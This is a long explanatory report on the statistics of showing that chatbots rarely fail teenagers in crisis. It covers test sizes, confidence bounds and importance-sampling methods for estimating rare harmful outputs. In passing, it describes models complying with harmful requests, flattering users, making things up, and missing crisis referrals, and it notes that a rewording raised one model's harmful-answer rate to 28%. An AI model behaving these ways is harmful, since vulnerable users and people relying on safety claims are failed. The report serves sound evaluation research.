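Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. On September 22, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor in every category. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five categories and lower on self-harm, though the drop was not statistically significant.

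These scores come from a set of hard cases, and OpenAI again warns that they don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. OpenAI says it tests its models to ensure their behaviour meets its "safety bar", but it doesn't put a number on that bar in its account of these tests. Readers can see that one model scored better than another, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if it had scored ten points lower.

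The improvement in OpenAI's scores is consistent with the Institute's findings. OpenAI measures how well answers follow its standards for teenagers, while the Institute checks for a particular kind of referral. An answer that refuses to discuss self-harm methods and recommends talking to a parent could do well on OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's. The Institute also tested ChatGPT as a teenager would use it, with whichever model and settings the account had.

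Anthropic divides some of its results by signs of crisis instead of by age. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reports scores on single messages that show a clear risk separately from scores on longer conversations. The company's terms have long restricted Claude to adults. Character.AI allowed teenagers on its service for years, then announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Excluding minors works only when the company correctly identifies their age.

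Google and Meta have both allowed teenagers to use their assistants. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Google's Gemini as "High" risk, in both its under-13 version and its version with teen protections, and Meta AI as "Unacceptable". Common Sense Media rates Claude "Moderate" and xAI's Grok "Unacceptable". These ratings cover whole products, including privacy, and the Institute has changed its tests over time, so they give only a rough comparison and can't be converted into failure rates.

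A narrower comparison by Common Sense Media (2025) looked at mental-health support for teenagers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs", warning signs that a user drops over several messages. The chatbots often focused on a medical explanation or a side issue when they should have referred the teenager to professional help. A pass mark for clear disclosures would not detect this problem, because there may be no clear disclosure in any single message.

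### What the law requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was one of the first state laws on companion chatbots. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

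SB 243 sets numbers for the timing of reminders and the size of damages, but not for the share of suicidal messages a protocol may miss before it stops being adequate. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Like OpenAI's hotline data, that count leaves out the people who should have received a referral but didn't. An operator that issued 100,000 referrals might have missed 1,000 people in crisis or a million, and a rise from one year to the next wouldn't show whether its protocol had improved. Legislators could make the reports much more useful by also asking for an estimate of missed referrals, based on an audit of a random sample of conversations.

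New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Other rules cover how the service is designed. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that a new California law will require companies to switch off certain advertising and data-sharing settings for teenagers. A regulator can check such a setting by opening an account, which is much easier than checking how a chatbot responds to thousands of people in distress.

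European rules are broader but set no maximum failure rate either. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to minors every year and pay for an independent audit. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services on which users share content to have proportionate systems designed to keep children from encountering material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. As passed in 2023, the Act covers those services and search engines, so it applies to some chatbots but not to every private conversation with one. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* calls for more targeted and harmonised rules that build on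 these laws.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer requiring procedures over setting numerical limits. A regulator can quickly read a company's protocol, and can fine a company that doesn't have one. To enforce a limit of one missed referral in 10,000, it would need access to private conversations or a very large test, as well as an agreed definition of a missed referral. But a company can follow every step of its protocol and still fail many of the people the protocol is meant to protect, and a regulator that checked only the paperwork would not find out.

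## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than one crisis referral in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 test conversations without a single miss. At a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, the tester rules out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time, so the borderline case is

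(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
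| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 |

The rule also works in reverse. If n tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An upper 95% confidence bound is a value computed from test results that will lie above the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For example, Stamatis and colleagues reported a bound of 0.5%, which is 3/600, after clinicians reviewed 600 of Ash's conversations.

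The 95% confidence level is a convention, and choosing a different level changes the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, needs 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Showing the same rate would take 59 runs at 95% confidence and 90 runs at 99%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is just under 0.6%.

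Kaur also calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 answers without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

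A reported failure rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' published results, and adds that 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't say how it rounded the figure. For example, four failures in 1,000 tests, or 0.4%, is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

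### When some tests fail

Testers need a more general formula once failures occur. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For x failures in n tests, its upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. With no failures, only the first term remains, so the formula is the same as before.

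The audit of Ash found three failures in what may have been 536 at-risk conversations. That is an observed rate of 0.56%, with an upper bound of about 1.4%.

Some researchers report both a lower and an upper bound, and split the 5% chance of error between them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this even when there are no failures, so its upper bound is about 3.7 divided by the number of tests, instead of the 3 used in the rule of three. Two published bounds are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

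Nazeri and colleagues applied the interval to one model's repeated answers to one prompt. At a low temperature they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At a higher temperature they saw four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared. A tester who had stopped just before a jump would have reported a noticeably better result.

### Scoring 95% and proving 95%

Common Sense Media's pass mark for clear crisis disclosures is a 95% detection rate. A chatbot whose true detection rate is exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of detecting 59 disclosures out of 59, so a perfect score on 59 tests shows with 95% confidence that a chatbot meets the mark. If the chatbot misses one disclosure, the same confidence requires 93 tests. Two misses require 124 tests, and ten require 336.

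Ten misses in 336 tests is a score of 97%. A score of exactly 95% never proves a 95% detection rate, however many tests are run, because the upper bound on the miss rate is always above the observed 5%. If a chatbot misses five disclosures in 100 tests, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. A chatbot that detects only 93% of disclosures would score 95% or better on 100 tests about 29% of the time.

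A small test can also fail a good chatbot by chance. A chatbot that detects 99% of disclosures has only a 55% chance of a perfect score on 59 prompts. A test with 181 prompts that allows up to four misses gives the same 95% confidence, and this chatbot would pass it 96% of the time.

Showing that a chatbot is well below the target takes far less evidence. A chatbot with a true detection rate of 95% would miss about 10 of the 201 crisis referrals in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test. ChatGPT's teen mode missed about 52, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. But the 201 prompts covered at least seven topics, so there were fewer than 30 per topic on average. Even a perfect score on 29 prompts on one topic would have shown only that the detection rate for that topic was above 90%.

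The tester must choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a tester runs 59 tests, sees one miss and decides to add 34 more, because 93 tests with one miss also meet the standard. A chatbot that misses exactly 5% of the time now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. If the tester extends the test again after a second miss, the probability rises further.

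*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in tests of whether a model can follow tens of thousands of events in a long text. Before each run, the researchers fixed the random seeds used to generate the texts. A single failure in 299 texts would rule out a 99% claim, so they also planned a separate set of 473 texts that could tolerate one failure.

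### Many answers to the same prompt

The formulas apply only to independent tests, and ten answers to one prompt are not independent. If the prompt is easy, the model will probably handle it well every time. The tester learns a lot about that prompt's elicitation probability but little about other prompts.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language models. If a test has m answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the tester divides the total number of answers by the "design effect",

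1 + ρ(m − 1).

In a hypothetical test with 100 prompts, 10 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 182 independent tests. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, while a tester who ignored the correlation would report 0.3%.

Drawing more answers per prompt hardly helps. With the same 100 prompts and the same correlation, even a million answers to each would be equivalent to at most 200 independent tests. Writing 900 new prompts would help far more.

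The correction requires an estimate of ρ, which the tester can't make when no test fails. It is safer in that case to count each prompt as one test, however many answers it has. If 100 prompts produce no failures, the bound is 3%.

The effect can be large in real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error. Since that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP was only about as informative as a test with a ninth as many questions, all independent.

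Failures can also cluster on a detail that a tester would never think to vary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three small models on huge numbers of variations of simple maths problems. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who wrote a thousand versions without 2/7 would have missed most of the failures. Crisis prompts that reuse the same few characters or phrases could miss failures in the same way.

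### A small group inside a large test

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a person in crisis, and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate for all users is 0.03%. For people in crisis, only their 100 conversations count, so the bound is 3%. A chatbot that failed them 3% of the time and never failed anyone else would have an overall failure rate of 0.03%, so finding no failures in this test does not rule out such a chatbot.

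Each group therefore needs a sample large enough for its own limit. With the invented limits of one in 10,000 for a vulnerable teenager and one in 10 for a typical adult, a developer needs 29,956 clean tests for the teenager and 29 for the adult. If it divided its tests in proportion to its users, it would run most of them for typical adults, who need far fewer.

Only the company itself can find enough conversations in ordinary traffic. About 0.05% of ChatGPT's messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample would need about 60 million messages to include 30,000 such messages. OpenAI handles that many in under an hour, but a person or a detector has to find the relevant ones, and a detector will overlook some of the cases in which the chatbot also missed the danger.

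Outside testers usually have to create the conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's staff and experts hold them from accounts set up for a specific age. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* describes this method as realistic but slow. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, 30,000 conversations for each of four groups would take about 10,000 hours, or five people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but testing against a limit of one in a million would take 500 people a year. A model can grade conversations far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass threshold to account for them.

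### Many categories at once

A developer that tests several groups for several types of failure can easily have 20 separate results. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly at the limit in all 20. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A developer that releases the chatbot only if all 20 categories pass doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests, because a bad category still has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does need to correct for them if it opens the chatbot to whichever groups pass, or if it tests 20 versions of a model and releases one that passes.

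The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories tested. With 20 categories, each result must have only a 0.25% chance of occurring if the failure rate were at the limit. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 6, so each category needs twice as many tests. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that uses decades-old methods to make such corrections and account for repeated answers.

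Requiring every category to pass has a different drawback, which is that a good chatbot can fail by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is a tenth of the limit in each of the 20 categories, and the developer runs the minimum number of tests, so that a single failure in a category means it doesn't pass. Each category then has a 74% chance of passing, but the chance that all 20 do is about one in 400. A developer that wants a good product to pass has to pay for more tests in each category, so that the category can pass despite some failures.

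### Retesting after a fix

When a test uncovers a failure, the developer usually fixes it and runs the test again. A perfect second score shows that the chatbot now handles those cases, but it gives no upper bound on the overall failure rate, because the developer changed the chatbot in response to those same cases.

The fix may also have broken something else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fixed program seems to be a long run without failures. For a chatbot, this means testing it on prompts that the developers have not seen. The old prompts are still useful for checking whether a later update brings the same failures back.

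Repeated fixing also has diminishing returns. The most common faults show up first, so each later fix tends to remove a rarer one and improve the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time the program could then run without failing. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new average.

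### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same arithmetic with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the system just met that requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

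Chatbot testers are in a better position than testers of flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that the same requirement would take 16 days to test if the software received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. A flight computer handles many inputs per second, but one person might have a dangerous conversation with a chatbot only a few times a year, and a company can run thousands of test conversations at once. However, Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is certainly true of a conversation about suicide.

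Measuring each safeguard separately and multiplying the results can save tests, but only if the safeguards' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, several versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* concludes that if the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts offers no advantage over testing the whole system.

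According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, there is an even chance that it will fail before running that long again. Such an observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. They also report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which is the same rate as the invented limit for a vulnerable teenager.

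In the best-known modern version of this calculation, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

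That was the smallest of their three mileage estimates. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion. If the cars really were 20% safer, a test of that length would have an 80% chance of showing it.

Chatbot developers also need far more tests to measure a failure rate, or to show that it has improved, than to show that it is below a limit. About 30,000 tests without a failure can show that the rate is below one in 10,000. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a new model's rate is 20% lower than a known rate of one in 10,000 would take about 1.2 million tests. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million runs, so they use importance sampling, testing where failures are common and reweighting the results.

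Some engineers object to using these statistics for software at all. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) challenge the claim that software fails randomly, as worn-out hardware does. Butler and Finelli answer that a faulty program always fails on the same inputs, but those inputs arrive unpredictably. The objection is weaker for chatbots, whose output is partly random. But a chatbot's failure rate still depends on who uses it, so the rate may change when the users do.

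### Starting from what is already known

The calculations so far ignore what the tester knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge as a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the test results then update. A tester with good reason to expect a low rate needs fewer tests.

Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is either one in a million, which was the developer's goal, or one in 10,000, which is just too high. Every clean test makes the lower rate slightly more likely. The number of clean tests it takes to become 95% sure of the lower rate depends on the starting point:

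| Initial confidence in the lower rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 52,000 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

Someone who starts out 50% sure needs almost exactly as many tests as the zero-failure formula requires, and someone who starts out 90% sure needs a quarter as many. The last row shows the main objection to the method, which is that a person who is already 95% sure needs no tests, so the claim is based entirely on the prior.

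Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. The assessor gives only a few beliefs that they can defend, rather than a complete prior, since people tend to fill in the details with convenient assumptions. The method then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

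An assessor who starts out confident also needs more evidence once failures occur. In another of their examples, the cars have had 43 fatal accidents. The standard method requires about 5 billion miles to support the safety claim, while an assessor who began 90% confident that the cars met the goal needs 79 billion. In the chatbot example above, a single failure would raise the number of tests needed from 7,500 to about 54,000.

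A developer might base 90% confidence that its new chatbot meets the limit on its record with earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier chatbots that all met the limit would therefore justify 90% confidence. But the developer would need to have shown that each of the eight met it, which takes as many tests as before, and the new chatbot would need to resemble them closely.

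Evidence from an earlier version has the same weakness. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its maker then updates the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% sure the new version is no worse, the car must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive another 170 million, more than it drove before the update. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on difficult mental-health conversations, so a chatbot developer would find it hard to justify being 99% sure that an update is no worse.

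Even with a cautious prior, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the records are vague. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how this can happen when a system can fail either by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but the log records only that a failure occurred. A chatbot developer's log should therefore distinguish missed crises from needless referrals.

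A developer that relies on a prior can make its claim easier to check by publishing the prior, the reasons for it, and the result for someone who started with much less confidence. If 10,000 clean tests convince only the person who started out 90% confident, readers can see that the disagreement is about the developer's record, and that another 42,000 clean tests would convince even someone who started at 10%.

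## Can chosen samples replace millions of random tests?

Testers can use chosen samples instead of random ones to measure a kind of failure they already know how to provoke, but not to show that other kinds are rare. The main technique is importance sampling, which reweights results from tests where failures are common.

### Reweighting the failures

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot answers one particular prompt harmfully. Instead of asking the chatbot itself, the tester asks a modified version that gives harmful answers far more often. For each answer x, they calculate the probability p(x) that the original would write exactly that answer and the probability q(x) that the modified version would, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other answer, the estimated failure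 rate from n answers is

(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summing over i from 1 to n.

In an invented example, the modified version fails once in ten runs, and the original is about 10,000 times less likely to write each of those failures, so each gets a weight of about one in 10,000. A thousand runs of the modified version then produce about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 for the original. With about 100 failures of equal weight, the random error is roughly 10%. The tester would need about ten million runs of the original to see as many failures.

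In practice, the weights are uneven. A single extra failure with a weight of 0.01 would double the estimate from the other 100, so testers should report how the weights are spread as well as the number of failures.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as the modified version can write every failure that the original can. Most language models give almost any text some probability, so this condition is easy to meet in theory. But if the modified version has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a failure, a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it.

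### Moving towards the inputs that fail

The same formula works for choosing prompts, where p is how often a prompt normally comes up and q is how often the tester uses it. Kim and colleagues applied it to their maths problems, which were templates with slots for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions. The fraction 2/7 was behind most of one model's failures on one template, and other templates had similar patterns. On a second template, a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures. On a third, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

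To find such values, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely.
2. Pick out the problems that the model gets wrong.
3. Make the values in those problems more likely in the next round.
4. After ten rounds, estimate the failure rate with the reweighting formula.

In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as this method for an equally narrow margin of error. Most of the reductions were far smaller, though usually more than twofold, and on one template Gemini's failures were so spread out that the method needed almost as many runs as random testing.

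The 156-fold saving also depends on an unusual definition of failure. Gemini answered each problem 16 times, and only a wrong majority vote counted as a failure. Voting removes one-off mistakes and leaves consistent ones, which are easier to target. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template nearly disappeared. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on single answers, which are what a person in crisis gets.

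These templates were for maths problems, which have known answers and a short list of slots. For a crisis conversation, the tester would have to decide what to vary, such as the user's age or how directly they mention suicide. The search can't find a failure caused by a slang term that isn't in any slot. The method also adjusts each slot separately, so it is less suited to finding failures that need a combination, such as a 13-year-old user joking about dying.

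The search also has nothing to guide it until it finds a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 problems have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Kim and colleagues left out the efficiency results for models and templates with too few failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly calls training a model to predict rare failures a difficult rare-event problem in itself.

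A score with many levels can guide the search before any complete failure appears. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used such a score to study excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to either model's internals. They kept the prompts that drew the longest answers, varied them, and repeated this with a higher threshold. If one in ten of the prompts at each stage passes the next threshold, the probability of passing five thresholds is one in 100,000. Some of the paper's estimates took only 200 runs.

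However, the prompts were strings of randomly chosen word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Length is also easy to measure by degrees, whereas a crisis referral is either in the answer or missing.

### Sampling from a less safe version

To make the modified version, Angell and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. If too much is added, though, the model writes failures that the original would almost never write, and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore blended the two versions' word probabilities and could switch back to the original after the first few words. They used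 a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

For each of the 313 harmful requests, they then compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted answers with one from 10,000 ordinary answers, and the two generally agreed. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also tested two small models on harmless but leading questions, measuring how often they flattered the user or made things up. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer of the two. Flattery is more similar than bomb-making to agreeing with a user's delusion, but there were only 20 questions for each trait.

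The accuracy of the lowest estimates is unknown. Even the benchmark is rough, because ten failures in 10,000 ordinary answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any request that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers. One of their published estimates, for Microsoft's Phi-4, is five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary answers.

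Even an accurate estimate may apply only to the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the chatbot. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance with the worst rewording. A developer would therefore need estimates for many phrasings of the same disclosure, and a way to use them to predict the rates for phrasings it hasn't tested.

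The method requires access to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. It has also been tried only on single replies. Angell and colleagues propose extending it to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights of successive replies. These products would vary much more than the weights of single replies. If the weight of each of five replies could vary threefold, the weight of the conversation could vary 243-fold.

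Reweighting can't correct the grader's errors either. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a perfect estimate of how often it flags answers will be at least about one in 1,000, even if the true failure rate is one in 100,000.

### Exaggerating a failure and extrapolating back

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with two versions of a model, from before and after training meant to suppress a failure. The training changed the probability of each possible next word. ALE reverses that change and then continues past the earlier version in the same direction, creating a series of increasingly unsafe versions.

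Next, the researchers choose one version in which failures are common but not nearly universal. They do this without grading any answers, by measuring how far each version's writing has drifted from that of the earlier model. They then grade about 1,000 answers from the chosen version to estimate its failure rate. They use the word probabilities of the failing answers to estimate how quickly that rate falls as the exaggeration is reduced. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, which the researchers extend back to the trained model. In an invented example, if 12% of answers failed and the rate fell fivefold with each step, a model five steps back would fail about four times in 100,000.

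The researchers tested ALE on insecure computer code written by the small open model Qwen3-8B. In one case, the time the program took to compare two secret codes could reveal the secret. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a separate direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same answers as a cross-check. This worked well for short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way. Longer pieces could fail in several ways, and the exaggerated version didn't always produce the same failures as the trained model. The table shows five of the 12 results for longer code. Ideally, the estimate divided by the direct count would be 1.

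| Share of the model's directly counted failures that also appeared in the exaggerated samples | Rate by direct count | Straight-line estimate ÷ count | Reweighted estimate ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 290 in 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the count, so the error could not be detected from the interval. In the second row, the reweighted estimate was 11 times too high, which can happen when the sample includes one rare failure with a large weight. The straight-line estimate was closer to the count in both rows, but it was about eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth.

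Reichherzer and colleagues could fill in the first column only because they had counted the model's failures directly. Someone who used ALE to avoid that count wouldn't know which row described their case. A large gap between the two estimates would be a warning, but in the third row both estimates were far too low.

### Failures that the samples never reach

Testers of crisis responses could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a chatbot can fail a suicidal user in two ways. It describes a method in one conversation out of 100,000, and it gives a kind answer without a crisis referral in one out of 1,000. A tester uses a modified version that describes a method in one run out of ten but gives the kind, incomplete answer in only one run out of a million. (All these numbers are invented.)

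If 1,000 testers each did 1,000 runs, about 999 would never see the missing referral and would report a failure rate of about one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. The remaining tester would see it once, give it a weight of 1,000 and report a failure rate of about 100%. The average of the estimates would be right, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every tester would conclude that the chatbot is much safer than it is.

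Kim and colleagues limit this problem by drawing 10% to 50% of their final sample from the normal distribution of problems. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents absurdly high estimates. But only about 100 of 1,000 runs would then be normal ones, and a tester would still fail to catch the missing referral about 90% of the time. The other 900 runs add almost no chance of catching a failure that the modified version hardly ever produces.

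Testers can also use only the original model and spend more effort on answers that seem to be going wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial answers by the model's internal activity, copies some of those in small groups and drops some of those in large ones. Each group keeps its total weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look worrying. The method might continue 500 copies of these with a combined weight of 1%, and 500 of the others with a combined weight of 99%. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

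Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the partial answers are grouped. A bad grouping wastes effort and can produce an estimate of zero, but the average over many repetitions is still correct. The same samples can be regraded under another definition of failure, whereas a modified model built to produce one failure may rarely produce another. A developer could grade one set of answers by the standard for adults and then by the standard for 13-year-olds. The second estimate might be much less precise, because the first definition guided the sampling.

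### Checking the estimates

Physicists and chemists have long had to check whether a simulation has explored enough of the possibilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses their methods to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The program takes a finished story, deletes everything after a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that favours harder text. Repeating this produces a chain of increasingly unusual stories, and a statistical correction is used to estimate how often the model would normally write such text.

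The researchers ran several chains and used four checks:

- They discarded results for which the chains disagreed too much, using a standard measure called the Gelman–Rubin statistic.
- They recalculated the estimates from random selections of the chains to get confidence intervals.
- They compared results from half of each run with results from the full run.
- They compared the estimates with about four million ordinary stories.

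For the rarest text, doubling the length of the run changed some estimates by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. A developer could accept that uncertainty if the estimate were 1,000 times lower than the limit, but not if it were half the limit.

Such checks can detect an unstable search, but not a kind of failure that every chain missed, because the chains' results would still agree. That failure could appear only in the ordinary samples, and only if it were common enough.

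The search did find text that few testers would have thought to include. Some of the hardest text was one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. A search can therefore uncover unexpected failures if its score responds to them. For very rare failures, Dorman and colleagues recommend a score that changes gradually and tracks the failure closely. For missing referrals, the score might measure how directly an answer addresses the danger, but a developer would have to show that low scores correlate with missing referrals.

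Researchers also need a fair way to compare estimation methods that sometimes find nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that common scoring rules break down when an estimate is exactly zero. Earlier researchers had avoided this by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives an estimate p of a true rate q the penalty

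∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from q to p.

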